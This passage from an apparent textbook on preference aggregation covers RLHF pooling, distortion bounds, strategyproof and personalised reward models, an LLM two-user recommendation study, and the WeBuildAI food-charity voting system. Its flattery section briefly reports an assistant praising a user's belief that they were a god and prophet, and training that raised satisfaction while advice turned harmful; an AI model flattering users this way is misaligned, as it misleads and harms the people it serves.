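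The researchers then trained a model to predict a range of scores for each answer, with a wide range when judgements conflict. Ranking answers by the low end of the range reduced the failures to 13%, while accuracy at judging helpfulness fell only from 68% to 66%. This method doesn't require data on which question each rater was answering.

### How noise reveals the strength of a preference

Suppose that 60% of users value answer A at 1 and answer B at 0.9, while the other 40% value A at 0 and B at 1. The average value is 0.94 for B and 0.6 for A. If everyone always chooses the answer they value more, A wins 60% of the comparisons. When there are only two answers, a pooled model gives the higher score to the one that wins more than half of the comparisons, so it scores A above B.

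Siththaranjan and colleagues describe a more realistic case, in which a company trains an assistant to advise students on college applications. Most of its customers have high incomes and would rather not read about Pell Grants, aid for poorer American students. The pooled model learns to leave the grants out, which slightly helps the majority and badly hurts the students who need the money.

But in the Bradley–Terry model, people sometimes choose the answer they value less. Theorists often add a sharpness β to the formula, with a higher β meaning less noise, so that the probability of choosing x over y is

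1 / (1 + exp(−β(u(x) − u(y)))).

With β at 1, users in the larger group choose A only 52% of the time, because it is barely better for them. Users in the smaller group choose B 73% of the time. A therefore wins about 42% of all comparisons (0.6 × 0.525 + 0.4 × 0.269), and the pooled model correctly ranks B higher.

| Sharpness β | How often people choose an answer worth 1 over one worth 0 | How often A beats B | Higher score |
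|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73% | 42% | B |
| 5 | 99.3% | 38% | B |
| 20 | Almost always | 53% | A |
| No noise | Always | 60% | A |

Noise in people's choices helps because inconsistent choices show that a preference is weak. When β is small, the probability of choosing x over y is close to 1/2 + β(u(x) − u(y))/4, which is linear in the utility difference. Averaging it over many people therefore gives the same formula applied to their average utility difference. In the example, users value A 0.34 less than B on average, so with β = 1 the formula predicts that A will win 41.5% of comparisons, close to the true 42%.

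As β rises, the curve flattens at both ends. Someone who already chooses B 99% of the time can't show through their choices that they care ten times as much as someone else. In this example, the pooled model makes the wrong choice once β passes about 16.

*The Sign Estimator* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2025) gives an extreme example. Suppose 70% of people value an option 1 unit more than the alternative, and 30% value it M units less. With β at 1, the option wins at least 51% of comparisons however large M is, so the pooled model recommends it even if it would be a disaster for the 30%.

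### How much average welfare pooling can lose

Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, measure this kind of loss by a method's distortion, which is the largest possible ratio of the best achievable average welfare to the average welfare the method delivers. The maximum is taken over all populations whose values lie between 0 and 1. When β is 20 in the example above, the best achievable average is 0.94 and the pooled model delivers 0.6, a ratio of 1.57 for that population.

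Some loss is unavoidable. If each person gives only one comparison, no method can guarantee a distortion below

(β/2) × (1 + exp(−β)) / (1 − exp(−β)).

This is 1.08 when β is 1, about 2.5 when β is 5, and 10 when β is 20. People with a β of 5 choose a worthless answer over an ideal one only about once in 150 comparisons, but no method can guarantee them more than about 40% of the best average.

Pooled training does worse than this limit. If drift from the starting model is unrestricted, its distortion is at least about β and at most a constant multiple of β². Gölz and colleagues found populations in which distortion grows exponentially with β when drift is restricted.

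In 2026 Nika Haghtalab, one of the paper's three authors, co-wrote a reply with Oko, Ulichney and colleagues that reached a more favourable conclusion. *Distortion of AI Alignment Revisited* traces the exponential loss to a mismatch between the answers that raters compare and the answers the starting model tends to give. A Borda score measures how well an answer does against the others in the comparison data. If the starting model would hardly ever give those other answers, beating them is weak evidence of which of its likely answers is best.

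The reply analyses a version of RLHF that caps extreme scores. In a typical case, its distortion is roughly proportional to β × B, where B is the logarithm of the largest ratio between an answer's frequencies in the two sources. For example, if no answer is more than ten times as common in one source as in the other, B is at most 2.3. If the sources match, distortion is proportional to β, which is within a constant factor of the best possible. Developers can therefore reduce the risk by asking raters to compare the starting model's answers instead of reusing comparisons collected for another model.

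Both papers prove worst-case bounds, so neither estimates how much welfare users of real assistants lose. They also assume that everyone has the same β. If β differs between people, consistent choices can be mistaken for strong feelings, as with Ann and Ben.

Even a small difference in scores can have a large effect on the assistant. With β at 20, the pooled model scores A only 0.11 higher than B. If the starting model gives the two answers equally often, training with t at 1 raises A's share to 53%, while training with t at 20 raises it to 91%. Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024) argue in *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF* that the penalty on drift itself biases the result. They call the extreme case, in which minority preferences have almost no effect, "preference collapse".

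### Other ways of combining raters' judgements

Nash learning from human feedback uses no scores. It looks for a mixture of answers that no other mixture would beat in a vote, a rule voting theorists call maximal lotteries. If one answer beats every other by majority, and there is no limit on how far the assistant can drift from its starting model, it always gives that answer. In a cycle like Dong and colleagues' example, where majorities prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, it gives each answer a third of the time.

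Gölz and colleagues prove that the Nash method has the lowest distortion any method can guarantee, with or without a limit on drift. But people who ask the same question may get different answers by chance. A method with the best worst-case guarantee can also do worse than others in some cases. When β is 20 in the 60/40 example, the Nash method chooses A, just as ordinary training does.

A developer can instead maximise the welfare of the worst-off group. This favours B, because its worst-off group gets 0.9 and A's gets 0. But a tiny group can then outweigh everyone else. For example, an answer worth 0.5 to everybody would beat one worth 1 to 99% of users and 0.4 to the rest. The method also requires comparing levels of welfare between groups, and comparisons of answers don't show what level counts as zero for each person.

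*Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues, 2026) proposes a compromise that maximises average welfare while limiting how much any person or group may lose, though somebody still has to set that limit.

Aouad and colleagues' sign estimator keeps the reward model but changes how it is fitted. Ordinary training fits the model to win rates. In a simplified setting, this amounts to weighting each person by the average of p(1 − p) over pairs of answers, where p is the person's probability of choosing one answer over the other. A p of 0.5 contributes 0.25 to that average and a p of 0.95 contributes about 0.05, so training gives less weight to people with clearer preferences. The sign estimator counts only how many comparisons the model's scores predict correctly.

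With enough data, the sign estimator ranks answers correctly by average welfare if people's values are spread symmetrically around the average. The 60/40 population isn't symmetric, and with only two answers the sign estimator would choose the same one as ordinary training. The researchers also tested it on AI models built to imitate real people, without forcing the models' preferences to be symmetric. Its scores disagreed with the simulated population's average preferences on 8% of pairs, compared with 12% for ordinary training.

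These methods all produce one policy for everybody. An assistant that knows something about its users can do better by treating them differently. If it could tell the two groups in the example apart, it could give everyone their favourite answer and raise average welfare from 0.94 to 1.

*Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment* (Brodkey, Tamez and Roth, 2026) extends the Nash method in this direction. The developer lists groups in advance, such as beginners and French speakers, and a user can belong to several. The method uses one comparison per person to learn a policy that satisfies Gölz and colleagues' optimal bound within every group at once. If nearly all members of a group share a favourite answer, and the limit on drift allows the assistant to give it, the group's distortion approaches 1.

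The researchers tested their method on people's ratings of four coffees, from which they simulated one comparison per person. The distortion in the worst-served group averaged 1.08, against 1.28 for the ordinary Nash method. However, the precision for a group depends on how many of its own members the developer samples, so reaching a given precision for a group containing 1% of users takes about 100 times as many comparisons in total as reaching it for the whole population. The method also can't protect a group that nobody listed.

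### Raters who misreport their preferences

Raters who know how the developer combines their judgements may try to influence the result. Borda is easy to manipulate, and so are newer methods. *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues, 2025) shows this for a method that maximises total welfare and for one that protects the worst-off rater.

In their example for total welfare, one rater cares only about brevity and the other only about warmth. The first of two answers scores 0.5 on both qualities, and the second scores 0.75 on brevity and 0 on warmth. If both raters are honest, the first answer wins by a total of 1 to 0.75. But if the rater who likes brevity pretends to dislike warmth as strongly as they like brevity, the first answer's apparent total falls to 0.5 and the second answer wins. The dishonest rater gains 0.25 and the honest one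 loses 0.5.

With more raters and other features, a single dishonest person can destroy almost all the welfare the assistant could have provided. Kleine Buening and colleagues use the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem to prove that, with k raters, no method that removes every incentive to lie can guarantee more than 1/k of the best total welfare, or 1% with 100 raters.

They therefore propose a method that nearly removes the incentive, the Pessimistic Median of MLEs (maximum likelihood estimates). It fits a separate set of feature weights to each rater's comparisons, then takes the median weight for each feature. The median protects against exaggeration, as it did when the film club set its heating. To allow for estimation errors, the method then chooses the policy that does best in the worst plausible case.

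The most a rater can gain by lying is at most proportional to √(d/n), where d is the number of features and n is the number of comparisons per rater, so four times as many comparisons halve the bound. The bound on the welfare lost to using this method has two parts, proportional to √(d/k) and k√(d/n), where k is the number of raters. Adding raters reduces the first part but increases the second. If the number of raters doubles, each must make four times as many comparisons to keep the second part from growing.

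The guarantees hold only if the assistant can combine the features freely, but a real answer can't be both one sentence long and thorough. They also rely on the median weight being close to the average, which it isn't in the 60/40 example, where the median user slightly prefers A although B is much better on average.

Wojtowicz and colleagues study other ways to remove the incentive to lie, assuming the developer already has each person's reported weights. One is to hold a separate majority vote on each choice the assistant faces. Nobody can gain by exaggerating, because a vote counts the same however strongly the voter feels. Another is to pick one person at random and follow their preferences. In the 60/40 example, the vote chooses A, with an average welfare of 0.6. Picking a person at random leads to A 60% of the time and B 40%, for an expected average of about 0.74. Both fall short of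 the 0.94 that B would provide, because neither accounts for how strongly people feel.

### Personal reward models

Developers can avoid many of these conflicts by giving each user a personal reward model. Few users will compare thousands of answers, so most of the data for a personal model has to come from other people. One approach fits a small number of typical reward models, then describes each user as a weighted mixture of them. If there are five, the developer only needs to learn a new user's weights on those five models.

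Poddar, Wan and colleagues (2024) use a more flexible version in *Personalizing Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Variational Preference Learning*. Their software infers a short list of numbers that summarises a user's preferences. The reward model and the assistant both take this list as an extra input, so the same answer can receive different scores for different users.

A few comparisons can be enough to infer which group a user probably belongs to. Suppose the population contains the two groups from the 60/40 example and β is 5. Before a new user has compared anything, there is a 40% chance that they belong to the group that strongly prefers B. Members of that group choose B 99.3% of the time, and members of the other group choose it 38% of the time. If the user chooses B in the first comparison, the probability that they belong to the first group rises to 64%. If they then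 choose the equivalent of B in two more similar comparisons, it rises to 92%. If they instead choose A in the first comparison, it falls below 1%.

Real users don't fall into two known types, and learning their types from data is harder. Chidambaram, Seetharaman and Syrgkanis (2026), in *Direct Preference Optimization with Unobserved Preference Heterogeneity*, argue that raters should compare three answers because choices between two are not enough to recover hidden types. Unlike a single choice between two answers, a ranking of three shows which preferences go together in one person.

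Dividing raters into groups brought little benefit in a small test. Shashidhar, Mishra and Kotecha (2026), in *Exploring Re-inforcement Learning via Human Feedback under User Heterogeneity*, used 21 raters' comparisons of Reddit post summaries. A reward model trained on the pooled comparisons correctly predicted 52.1% of the held-out choices. Separate models for two groups of raters reached 53.2% and 52.7%. Guessing would get 50%, so the underlying model may have been too weak to show how much personalisation can help.

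The dataset used in that test had about 2,000 training comparisons per rater, far more than an ordinary user would provide. Brodkey and colleagues needed only one comparison per person but used groups the developer had already defined. Better pooling is also a serious alternative to personalisation. In Aouad and colleagues' tests, the sign estimator compared favourably with methods that model differences between people and must track each person's choices.

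Personal reward models can also help groups reach a decision. The Habermas Machine, for example, uses one to predict how each participant would rank draft statements.

### Flattery and narrowing

Raters often prefer answers that agree with them, so assistants learn to flatter. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes an April 2025 update that made OpenAI's GPT-4o extremely sycophantic. When a user said they felt like both a god and a prophet, the assistant praised this as powerful instead of questioning it.

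Ratings collected right after a conversation can miss the harm done by bad advice. In the experiments in *RLHS* (2025), training on immediate ratings steadily increased users' satisfaction while the advice became less useful, until it did more harm than good. *RLHS* proposes simulating what would happen if the user followed the advice, and collecting the rating after showing the outcome. Training on these later ratings greatly improved usefulness. The method depends on simulating the outcome well, which is easier for advice about a purchase than for advice about a marriage.

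Personalisation could make flattery worse. In a pooled model, raters who dislike a claim provide some protection against an assistant that praises it. A personal model for someone who enjoys agreement lacks this protection because that person's comparisons reward agreement. This is a prediction from how the models work. Neither the GPT-4o update nor the *RLHS* experiments involved personal reward models.

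An assistant adapted to one user may also narrow what that user sees. As with a social media feed, people can react only to what the software offers, so an assistant that wrongly stops giving someone long explanations may not get the feedback needed to correct the error. Pooling ratings narrows answers by giving everyone the majority's favourite. An assistant can reduce both problems by sometimes offering an answer it predicts will score lower, though some of these answers will be worse.

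Developers could also personalise only things such as tone, length and level of explanation, and use a common standard for facts. Style and facts are not always easy to separate, though, because the amount of detail in an answer can also determine which facts a user learns.

### Choosing for two users

Personal models don't settle what an assistant should do when two people ask it for one recommendation. Du (2026), in *Who Chooses How Preferences Are Aggregated?*, tested this with GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5 and Qwen 3.6 Plus. Each model saw two users' ratings of five options and had to help them choose one. Here is one of the cases:

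| | A | B | C | D | E |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First user's rating | 0 | 4 | 1 | 4 | 2 |
| Second user's rating | 4 | 2 | 9 | 4 | 2 |
| Total | 4 | 6 | 10 | 8 | 4 |
| Lower of the two | 0 | 2 | 1 | 4 | 2 |

Option C has the highest total, but the first user would dislike it. Option D has the highest minimum, so the less satisfied user is better off than under any other option. Researchers on group recommendation call choosing by the highest total "additive utilitarian" and choosing by the highest minimum "least misery".

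Du created 600 conflicts of this kind from random ratings on a scale from 0 to 10, and 600 more from real people's ratings of films. In some prompts, the users did not say how to combine their ratings. In others, they kept that decision for themselves and asked the model to consult them, and in others they told the model to choose a reasonable method.

| | GPT-5.6 Sol | Claude Sonnet 5 | Qwen 3.6 Plus |
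|---|---|---|---|
| **Recommended one option when users:** | | | |
| did not mention the rule | 93.3% | 97.9% | 96.1% |
| kept the choice of rule | 0.08% | 0% | 0% |
| left the rule to the model | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| **Chose the highest total when users did not mention the rule:** | | | |
| random ratings | 95.5% | 43.9% | 59.2% |
| film ratings | 55.6% | 26.9% | 60.9% |
| **Chose the highest total when users left the rule to the model:** | | | |
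| random ratings | 79.2% | 52.8% | 81.0% |
| film ratings | 58.3% | 40.5% | 86.0% |

When users said nothing about which rule to use, the models nearly always chose one themselves. When users told the models to leave that choice to them, the models almost always explained which option each rule would favour and asked which rule to use. Under the same instruction, the models still recommended an option in 83% to 100% of cases where both users had the same favourite, so the instruction did not simply make them reluctant to answer.

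Leaving the rule to the model made the outcome depend on which model the users had. With film ratings, Qwen chose the option with the highest total more than twice as often as Claude did. When Du repeated the same prompt, GPT changed its recommendation in 8% of cases, Qwen in 10% and Claude in 20%. Two people could therefore get a different result by asking again, and one of them might keep asking until they got the answer they preferred.

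The study used explicit ratings, and its film ratings came from people who had never planned to watch anything together. Real couples and colleagues describe their wishes in words, change their minds and bargain. They may also exaggerate. In the example above, the first user could make D the winner under either rule by rating it 10 instead of 4, which would raise its total to 14.

It makes more sense for an assistant to ask how to combine people's wishes when the stakes are high or one person would lose a lot. Being asked every time would be tiresome for small decisions like choosing lunch. Users can also name a rule themselves. When Du told the models which of the two rules to use, they picked the right option in all 1,500 trials.

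## A food charity whose stakeholders' models vote on each donation

Shops and caterers call 412 Food Rescue, a charity in Pittsburgh, when they have food that is about to expire. A dispatcher picks a food pantry, shelter or other non-profit organisation to receive it, and a volunteer drives it there. On a busy day, each dispatcher handles more than 100 donations, so there is no time to stop and ask stakeholders how to combine their wishes, as an assistant choosing for two people could.

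In the late 2010s, a fifth of the recipient organisations were getting 70% of the donations, because dispatchers in a hurry chose whatever was convenient and tended to remember the organisations they had helped recently. The charity wanted to spread the food more fairly, but its staff didn't know how much extra driving that should justify. Donors are often in wealthier areas, so sending each donation to the nearest recipient would favour places with less need.

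*WeBuildAI* (Lee, Kusbit and colleagues, 2019) describes a year-long attempt to answer this question by asking the people involved. Each participant got a model of their preferences, and the models voted on where each donation should go. Procaccia, one of the designers, still uses the case to teach virtual democracy.

### Building a model of each participant

The charity emailed its contacts to recruit participants for the study. The researchers ended up with 23 models: three for the charity's staff, eight for recipient organisations, six for volunteer drivers and six for donors. One married couple shared a model.

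In the first session, each participant answered 40 to 50 questions about pairs of imaginary recipients. For example, one might be ten minutes away in an area with little poverty and have received food last week, while the other might be 35 minutes away in a much poorer area and have received nothing for two months. The descriptions also covered the number of clients, local incomes, access to fresh food, the type of donation, and how many donations the organisation had received in the past three months. The researchers left out addresses and types of organisation because these could hint at the clients' race, gender or age and invite prejudice.

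Participants chose which organisation should get the food, so their models, like Tournesol's, describe what they think is best for others. The software fitted a Thurstone–Mosteller model to each person's answers, with a linear score for each recipient.

In the second session, participants wrote their own rules by giving points to each factor. Thirteen of them then answered another 50 to 100 comparisons so that the software could update their learned models. The 15 people who stayed to the end saw graphs of their learned model and their written rules, without knowing which was which, and chose the one that represented them better. Ten chose the learned model and five chose the written rules.

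Across the 14 participants with full results, the learned models matched an average of 83% of people's answers on 50 new comparisons, and the written rules matched 78%. For one volunteer, however, the learned model matched only 56%, barely better than guessing, while the written rules matched 80%.

This test favours the learned models because it measures agreement with the same kind of answers they were trained on. R2, who directed a shelter and food pantry, rejected the learned model even though it scored 90% and the written rules scored 76%. R2 thought policy should follow from principles, and distrusted the case-by-case answers used in both the training and the test.

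F3, a member of staff, expressed different priorities in the two sessions. The comparisons brought real deliveries to mind, and F3 concentrated on practical matters such as travel time. When writing rules, F3 favoured poorer areas. After seeing both models, F3 chose the one learned from the comparisons, judging that travel time and the date of the last donation mattered most in practice.

A designer who offers only one of these methods may therefore influence the policy without meaning to. F3's choice was especially important because staff models carried far more weight in the final vote than anyone else's.

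### Whether a linear score is good enough

A linear score has to rise or fall steadily with each factor. Several participants preferred medium-sized organisations to both small and large ones, which no linear score can express. Many of the written rules also scored factors in steps. For example, a rule might give no points to an organisation that received food within the past month and ten points to all others. A linear model would treat each extra week of waiting as equally important.

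Lee and colleagues tried curved functions and decision trees, but the linear models predicted people's answers better. They think the more flexible models did worse because each had to learn more numbers from the same few answers. A linear model was therefore the best one they could learn from roughly 100 comparisons per person, though participants' values may not have been linear.

Kitch and Shah (2026), in *Learning What Evaluators Value*, study people who rate something on several criteria and then give it an overall score. They assume only that a better rating on one criterion never lowers the overall score, and prove that for some such preferences, a linear model's errors are as large as those of random guessing, up to a constant factor. A linear model can also reverse the order of importance of two criteria. These are worst cases, but non-linear preferences seem to be common. Kitch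 and Shah cite interviews about who should get a donated kidney, in which 10 of 20 people used thresholds or other non-linear rules.

Their alternative can fit any function that never falls as a criterion improves, but it penalizes departures from a linear model. The software sets the size of the penalty by testing predictions on held-out data, so it can stay close to a linear model when data are scarce or preferences are linear. On hotel reviews from Tripadvisor, this reduced the avoidable part of the error by up to 69% compared with a linear model, though the improvement was small relative to the random variation in people's ratings.

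The method would help with thresholds in the food charity's case, but not with a preference for medium-sized organisations, since that preference rises and then falls as size increases. It would also need adapting to learn from pairwise comparisons instead of scores.

### How many votes each group gets

For each donation, every model ranks all the eligible recipients, and the software combines the rankings by Borda count. All but one of the participants thought that some groups should have more influence than others, and the researchers set the weight of each ranking by averaging the weights participants proposed.

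| Group | Models | Group's votes out of 100 | Votes per model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff | 3 | 46 | 15.3 |
| Recipient organisations | 8 | 24 | 3.0 |
| Volunteers | 6 | 19 | 3.2 |
| Donors | 6 | 11 | 1.8 |

Thirteen of the 15 people who answered gave staff the most weight, because staff run the service and see all of it. Nearly everyone, including the donors, ranked donors last or tied for last, because a donor's involvement ends when the food leaves the building.

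The weights can change the outcome. If staff and donors preferred one of two recipients and everyone else preferred the other, the staff and donors' choice would win by 57 votes to 43, even though only nine of the 23 models supported it.

Participants justified each group's voting weight mainly by what the group knows, but knowing how a service works is different from depending on it. The staff's models put much more weight on travel time and the date of the last donation than on other factors, whereas those of donors, recipients and volunteers tended to weigh everything except the organisation's size about equally. One volunteer, V6, trusted the charity less after seeing that its staff gave little weight to poverty, income and access to food.

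The staff also learned from the models that some volunteers gave the recipients' needs as much weight as short drives. They had assumed that volunteers cared mainly about short drives, which was true only of others. A staff member, F2, suggested that the charity had been hearing mostly from the volunteers who complained. The charity could use this information even if it never let the models vote.

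The software shows the dispatcher the twelve recipients with the highest Borda totals, how each group ranked them on average, and any factor on which a recipient stands out. The dispatcher makes the final choice. Almost all the participants liked this arrangement, because a dispatcher knows things that aren't in the software's data, such as which recipient loves peaches and will bake them into pies. Seven participants also asked to see each group's first choice, which was often missing from the twelve, as is typical of Borda.

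### Why the designers chose Borda

The models' rankings are predictions, and some of them will be wrong. Kahng, Lee and colleagues, several of whom also worked on WeBuildAI, therefore looked for a voting rule that would usually give the same result with predicted rankings as with people's true ones (*Statistical Foundations of Virtual Democracy*, 2019).

They describe prediction errors with the Mallows model, which dates from 1957. It treats each predicted ranking as a noisy copy of that person's true ranking, with a probability proportional to

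φ^d,

where d is the number of pairs in the wrong order and φ is a number between 0 and 1. The higher φ is, the noisier the predictions are. If someone's true ranking is A, B, C and φ is 0.5, the probabilities are as follows:

| Predicted ranking | Pairs in the wrong order | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | 0 | 38% |
| A, C, B or B, A, C | 1 | 19% each |
| B, C, A or C, A, B | 2 | 9.5% each |
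| C, B, A | 3 | 5% |

The prediction is most likely to swap options that are next to each other in the ranking. In this example, it puts A above B 67% of the time and A above C 76% of the time. In a ranking of ten options with the same φ, it puts the first above the last 99% of the time.

This is a problem for rules that follow head-to-head majorities. Suppose 100 people rank ten options. Sixty put A first and B second, while the other 40 put B first and A last. A beats B by 60 votes to 40. But the first group ranks A and B next to each other, so about 20 of its 60 predictions swap them. The second group ranks them nine places apart, so almost none of its predictions do. The predicted votes would favour B by about 60 to 40.

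Adding more voters in the same proportions makes this wrong result more certain. Kahng and colleagues prove that, at any level of noise, there are large groups of voters for whom every rule in this family will probably reverse a pair, even though all the true majorities are large. The family includes the well-known Schulze and Copeland methods.

In the true rankings, A gets 540 Borda points and B gets 840, and the noise is very unlikely to close so large a gap. The paper's main theorem shows more generally that if two options' average Borda scores differ by a clear margin in the true rankings, the chance that the predicted rankings reverse their order falls exponentially with the number of voters. Less precise predictions require a larger margin.

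The theorem shows only that Borda will probably give the same answer it would give with perfect information. It doesn't show whether that answer should be B or the majority winner, A. Kahng and colleagues also point out that the two results aren't directly comparable, because a margin in Borda points is different from a margin in a majority vote.

The theorem also guarantees little for a group as small as the charity's. Kahng and colleagues estimate that the charity's models predict about 90% of comparisons correctly. With 23 equally weighted voters, the formula in the proof would require a gap of four places between two recipients' average positions if the models were that accurate even for neighbours in a ranking. If 90% is the accuracy for recipients 50 places apart, the required gap is about 300 places, out of a possible 379 with 380 recipients. Two recipients picked at random from such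 a list are on average 127 places apart, so the second calculation is closer to the charity's situation.

Borda should do much better in practice than this worst-case bound. In simulations with 100 broadly similar voters and 40 options, it made no mistakes when φ was 0.3 or less. With more noise it made some, but they quickly became rarer as the gap between two options grew. Borda is also easy to explain. One staff member liked that it gives every organisation a score instead of counting only first choices.

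### When the models make the same mistake

The proof multiplies the probabilities of errors in different voters' models, which is valid only if the errors are independent. Suppose each of 23 models has a 20% chance of putting two recipients in the wrong order. If the errors are independent, the chance that most of the models are wrong is about 1 in 1,700. If the models are always right or wrong together, that chance is 1 in 5, and adding more models doesn't reduce it.

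The charity's models are likely to share some errors because they all use the same few factors. Ridge's *People over algorithms* gives examples of information that dispatchers have but the software lacks. A homeless shelter may be crowded because it is raining, or a community centre may have nobody to accept a delivery at 2:30 on Tuesdays because its manager is collecting her daughter from school. All 23 models would rank the shelter too low on a wet day, however accurately each represented its participant's values. If many participants prefer medium-sized organisations, their linear models will also tend to misjudge the same recipients.

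Even a single model's errors follow a pattern, unlike the scattered swaps that the Mallows model describes. A model that gives too little weight to poverty will rank all the recipients in poor areas too low.

The group weights also make the result more sensitive to errors. Three staff models have 46% of the votes, so independent errors average out only about as well as they would among 12 equally weighted voters. A dispatcher who knows about the rain can correct an error the models share if the shelter is among the twelve suggestions or the dispatcher thinks to look beyond them.

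### Who took part, and whether they could cheat

The participants were volunteers. All but one were white, which Lee and colleagues say reflects the makeup of the charity's volunteers and the city's non-profit staff. Fourteen of the 16 who answered background questions had a university degree. Eight of the 23 models belong to people who left after the first session or two and never confirmed that their model represented them.

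No models represented the people who eat the food. The charity held no contact details for them, for privacy reasons, and the researchers thought that most of them knew too little about how the deliveries worked. Staff at the recipient organisations represented them instead. They know their clients well, but they also have an organisation to run. A pantry manager might prefer regular deliveries of bread to unpredictable deliveries of fresh vegetables, and clients might disagree. Lee and colleagues planned to include clients in the next version.

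Participants' praise for the system is also hard to separate from their relationship with the researchers, who interviewed them several times over the year. All the participants said the charity's openness to different groups made the algorithm seem fairer. One donor, D2, thought it was fair partly because they had come to know and trust the people building it. A charity that installed the same software without those meetings might not earn the same trust.

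Lee and colleagues think stakeholders are unlikely to misreport their preferences strategically, because each model votes on many donations that nobody can foresee. They consider it "virtually impossible" to benefit from false answers, but say this needs testing in practice.

Their argument is convincing for someone who wants one particular donation, but less so for an organisation that wants more food in general. An organisation's size and the poverty rate of its neighbourhood are the same for every donation. The manager of a small pantry in a poor area could therefore exaggerate the importance of both, and the manager's model would favour the pantry every time. If this moved the pantry from the middle of that model's ranking to the top, it would rise about six places in the weighted average of all rankings. The same lie in a staff member's model would raise it about 29 places. A gain of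 six places could decide between two similar recipients, but it wouldn't be enough to get an unsuitable one chosen.

Honest voting can also leave a minority with little influence when a group makes the same kind of decision repeatedly. Chandak, Goel and Peters (2023), in *Proportional Aggregation of Preferences for Sequential Decision Making*, point out that if the most popular option always wins and 51% of the voters always agree, that 51% will get their way every time. Borda reduces this effect by counting lower preferences, but it doesn't guarantee a minority any share of the decisions.

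Chandak and colleagues study proportional voting rules. Under these rules, if the recipient organisations and volunteers, who together hold 43 votes, all approved of the same recipient for each donation, at least 43 of every 100 donations would go to a recipient they approved of. The charity's models already share out the food by favouring organisations that have waited longest, and proportional rules would also share out influence over the decisions.

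### A replay of 1,760 donations

Lee and colleagues tested the voting models on the charity's records for March to August 2018. For each of 1,760 past donations, the software chose among the recipients that accepted that type of food and would be open long enough that day. The researchers compared its choices with the dispatchers' choices.

| | Dispatchers | Voting models |
|---|---|---|
| Gini index of donations | 68 | 42 |
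| Share going to the less-served half of organisations | About 5% | About 20% |
| Median donations per organisation | 2 | 4 |
| Most donations to one organisation | 59 | 20 |
| Median distance | 6.15 miles | 5.5 miles |
| Median poverty rate in the recipient's area | 18.3% | 21.6% |
| Median household income in the recipient's area | $42,255 | $40,275 |

A Gini index of 0 means every organisation receives the same number of donations, and 100 means one organisation receives them all. Choosing recipients at random gave an index of 32, but this method does not account for need or distance.

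The models both improved fairness and shortened the drives, although the designers had expected to trade one for the other. This was possible because the dispatchers' choices were not especially efficient, since calling the most familiar pantry gives neither the shortest drive nor the fairest result. The models probably spread donations more evenly because an organisation that has just received food loses points, which lets others overtake it.

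But the simulated task was easier than the dispatchers' real one, because the software applied only some of the limits they face. A real pantry may not answer the phone or may have a full fridge. The software also made every choice itself, while in practice a dispatcher would choose from its twelve suggestions and might keep picking familiar recipients.

The Gini index also measures equality between organisations rather than between the people they serve. Among the study's participants, one organisation served 20 clients a month and another served 500. Giving both the same number of donations would be equal by this measure, but the smaller one would receive 25 times as much food per client.

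### What the charity used afterwards

In 2019 Kahng and colleagues described the system as "implemented". Lee and colleagues had built it into the charity's existing software, but they still described using it in the field as their next step. In a 2025 revision of their paper, Chandak and colleagues still list it among proof-of-concept systems.

The charity now uses a simpler tool. 412 Food Rescue developed the Food Rescue Hero platform, which about two dozen partner organisations also use, according to Axios' *Pittsburgh food rescue scales up as hunger deepens* (2025). In 2024 Food Rescue Hero added Suggested Nonprofits, a feature that gives dispatchers a ranked list of recipients for each donation. Food Rescue Hero's *Harnessing data for fairer food distribution* says that the feature grew out of research with Min Kyung Lee, WeBuildAI's lead author. The software first removes organisations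 that are closed or can't accept the food, then ranks the others higher if they are close to the donor or haven't received food for a while.

This description includes no stakeholder models and no vote. The two ranking factors it lists, distance and time since the last donation, are the ones staff weighted most heavily in 2019. Local food insecurity is missing because the available data don't cover all the areas where the partners work. The tool may reflect the staff's priorities because the platform already held the data for them, but the result is still close to what V6 was worried about.

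Suggested Nonprofits seems to spread donations more widely. Ridge, who works for Food Rescue Hero, reports that deliveries have doubled since the launch at the quarter of sites that received the fewest. Some of that increase would probably have happened anyway, because sites selected for having unusually few deliveries in one period tend to get more in the next. Ridge gives no comparison with similar sites that didn't use the tool.

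The charity has readily adopted algorithms for other jobs, which don't involve settling disagreements about who deserves the food. *A Deployment Study of a Data-Driven Volunteer Engagement System for Food Security* describes one that improves how the charity notifies volunteers about deliveries. *RescueLens* (2025) reports that the charity has also used a language model since May 2025 to sort volunteers' written feedback, and that 0.5% of donors cause more than 30% of the problems volunteers report.

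Alexandros Psomas, another of WeBuildAI's designers, later helped automate the choice of recipient completely, for a programme in Indiana that redirects rejected truckloads of food. *Automating Food Drop* (Mertzanidis, Psomas and Verma, 2024) describes a rule that needs no preference models. It finds the food bank nearest the driver's starting point and the one nearest the destination, and picks whichever has received less food per person it serves. The driver's route is never more than three times as long as the shortest one that passes a food bank, and in simulations for Indiana it was 12% longer on average. The researchers also prove that no rule with a limit below three can guarantee meaningful fairness in every case.

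The programme began using this software in April 2024. It measures fairness by food per person, so it doesn't treat a pantry with 20 clients like one with 500. Food banks can refuse a load, and after five refusals a person takes over the decision. But the designers decided what counts as fair and how far drivers should travel to achieve it, whereas in the Pittsburgh project stakeholders were asked those questions.

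## The Moral Machine and kidney exchange: one model of society's moral judgements

A dispatcher at the food charity can wait while 23 models vote on a donation, but a driverless car with failed brakes can't consult a model of everyone who has a view on whom it should hit in the split second it has. Some of the researchers behind the charity's system therefore proposed combining everyone's models into a single formula in advance.

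In *A Voting-Based System for Ethical Decision Making*, Noothigattu, Gaikwad and colleagues (2017) fitted models to 18.3 million choices made by 1.3 million visitors to the Moral Machine, a website that shows people imaginary accidents. For example, staying on course might crash a car into a wall and kill all three people inside, including a girl, while swerving would save them but kill an athlete and a dog crossing against a red light. The researchers meant the resulting formula only for cases where the car has no technical way to avoid the accident and the law doesn't settle what it should do.

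### From 1.3 million models to one

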